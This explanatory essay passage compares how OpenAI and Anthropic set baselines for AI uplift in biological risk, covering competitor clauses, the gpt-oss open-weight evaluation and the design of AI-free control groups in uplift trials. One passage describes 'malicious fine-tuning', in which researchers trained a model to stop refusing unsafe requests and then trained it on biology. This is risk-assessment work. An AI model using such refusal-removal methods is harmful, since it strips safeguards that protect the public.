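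The legal document also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It counts a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Smaller attacks are probably easier to carry out without AI, so it would be less safe to assume that the control group's success rate is close to zero, and a study of them would need a good estimate of that rate.

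### When a competitor releases first

OpenAI keeps the 2021 baseline when it classifies a model, but other companies' releases can affect what safeguards it requires. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, considering, among other things, the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence about how well those companies protect them.

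OpenAI also has a clause on "marginal risk", which applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards on three conditions:

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
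3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI included the third condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The condition should work between two companies that both follow the rule. If one lowers its safeguards to slightly above the other's, the other can't respond by lowering its own, because they would have to stay more protective than the first company's. But a third company with no such rule could release a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, and the other two could then lower theirs most of the way to that level.

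The first condition has the same weakness as the ten small steps. Several adjustments could together have a meaningful effect even if none did by itself. To avoid this, OpenAI would have to compare the current risk with the risk before its first adjustment, not just before its latest one.

Anthropic has been more open about changing its approach to competitors. Its earlier policy committed it to bringing its models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In 2026, it dropped that approach, arguing that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It reasoned that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

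Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends more demanding protections across the industry, strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model or reliably getting around its restrictions. It does not promise to meet the industry-wide standards alone, but some of its commitments apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are meeting them too.

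Both companies let their competitors influence how strict they are. OpenAI may do less if a competitor does less, but its clause requires a confirmed release and a public announcement. Anthropic promises to do more if its competitors do. Its change is broader in one respect, because it applies before any competitor has done anything, but it keeps a fixed minimum for biological and chemical weapons.

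Anthropic's recommended standard still does not fully specify the baseline. For known weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing its model. Anthropic does not say what date to compare against, so if a competitor's unprotected model had already made such harm more likely, a developer could claim that its own model had not made users any more likely to cause it.

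### How OpenAI justified an open-weight release

Before releasing the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI compared the larger one with models that people could already use. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that they gave more weight than in previous releases to what the model would add to existing technology, because OpenAI could do little to prevent misuse once people had downloaded it.

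OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a capable attacker could undo this training. The researchers therefore tried to imitate such an attacker, an approach they called "malicious fine-tuning". They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained it further on biology problems while it used a web browser. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

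OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that the company asked about biology:

1. Could an attacker train the model to reach High capability?
2. Would its release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?

The first question uses the fixed 2021 baseline because the definition of High includes it. To help answer it, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability.

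Comparing the new model with o3 is a sensible shortcut, because if o3 is below the threshold and the new model is no better, the new model should be below it too. But any mistake in the judgment about o3 carries over to the judgment about the new model. Test scores also don't show how far either model was from giving novices meaningful help, because the study included no novices. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, so the two models may have been close to the threshold.

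To answer the second question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained model was about as good as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek's model at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It did about as well as all three on long written questions about biological threats. It was significantly better than the others on a new troubleshooting test, which was based on methods that experts had used themselves and that were not available online. In SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model, even when that model could browse the web.

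Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do. They say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. The finding that it did not reach High capability was probably more important. If it had, OpenAI's framework would have required strong safeguards against misuse, which people can remove from an open-weight model. Even the marginal-risk clause would have been hard to use, because OpenAI would have had to keep its model better protected than the competitor's.

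The researchers retrained only their own model, gpt-oss. The other models might also have improved with similar training, so the comparison probably overstated the marginal risk from gpt-oss and understated the risk that the other models already posed.

Models with equal scores may still pose different risks. Wallace and colleagues point out that models may differ in how often they invent facts, or in how easily people can run and retrain them. A model that scores no higher than its competitors could still add risk if it runs on cheaper computers.

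A comparison with existing models can go out of date before publication. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study, after SecureBio had completed its analysis, so SecureBio's tests compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's model but not with the two newer ones.

Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability even if no single release is clearly a large advance.

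### Finding people without AI

Comparing models with each other is much easier than finding a control group that doesn't use AI. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 and discussed 16 studies with them, six of which were mainly about biology. Most of the practitioners were based in the United States. Only one worked for an AI company, so the interviews may not reflect how companies handle these problems in private.

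Even defining "without AI" is difficult. One practitioner gave the example of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Before it existed, programmers already had software that completed words and lines. People may once have called some of these tools AI and no longer do, so a researcher has to decide which of them the control group can use.

Participants in the control group may also break the rules by using AI. Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas people in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it, a risk ratio of 3. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, the control group's success rate rises to 15%, and the measured ratio falls to 2. People in the AI group can cause a similar problem by telling friends in the control group what they have learned.

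Practitioners suggested several ways to prevent this:

- giving participants restricted laptops or blocking websites
- monitoring the control group's use of AI
- keeping the two groups apart
- letting people admit to cheating afterwards without penalty, so that researchers can exclude their data

Paying participants to succeed makes them more like motivated attackers, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

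Stricter rules against AI use in the control group make the comparison clearer but less like real life. The Active Site trial had to block the AI summaries that people now see in search results to keep its control group free of AI. Some participants may also have become so used to chatbots that they search less well without them than people did a few years ago. An AI-free group in 2026 is therefore not the same as a group of people in 2021. If losing AI makes people worse at searching, a trial with an AI-free control group will overstate uplift relative to OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

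The AI group changes over time as well. One practitioner thought that someone who had never used a chatbot might gain little from it at first but succeed after six months of practice. Another noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests even though its name had not changed. If a second trial a year later finds more uplift, some or all of the increase could come from more experienced users or a control group that has become worse at working without AI, rather than from a better model.

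A moving baseline avoids the need for an AI-free group, but trials may be too slow to keep up with it. A new trial requires new participants and often takes months, so the developer may have replaced both the model and its predecessor by the time the trial has compared them. Researchers can quickly rerun a benchmark on a new model, which helps explain why OpenAI relied on test scores when it compared gpt-oss with its competitors.

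To make results easier to compare, Paskov and colleagues propose that researchers describe the technology or way of working that AI is replacing, and state both the study's control condition and the baseline for comparing it with other studies. Both should match the decision or threshold that the results will inform. For common settings, such as academic research, the field could agree on standard bundles of resources for control groups. Each bundle would need a date, because "internet search" meant something different in 2021 than it does now.

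They also suggest that developers keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers, which would stop a model from changing partway through a study. If the versions stayed available long enough, researchers could use both kinds of baseline in one trial by randomly assigning people to work without AI, with an older model or with a new one. If the success rates were 10%, 25% and 30%, the new model's risk ratio would be 3 against no AI and 1.2 against the older model. Because all three groups would work at the same time under the same rules, changes in the participants or the internet could not explain the difference between the two ratios.
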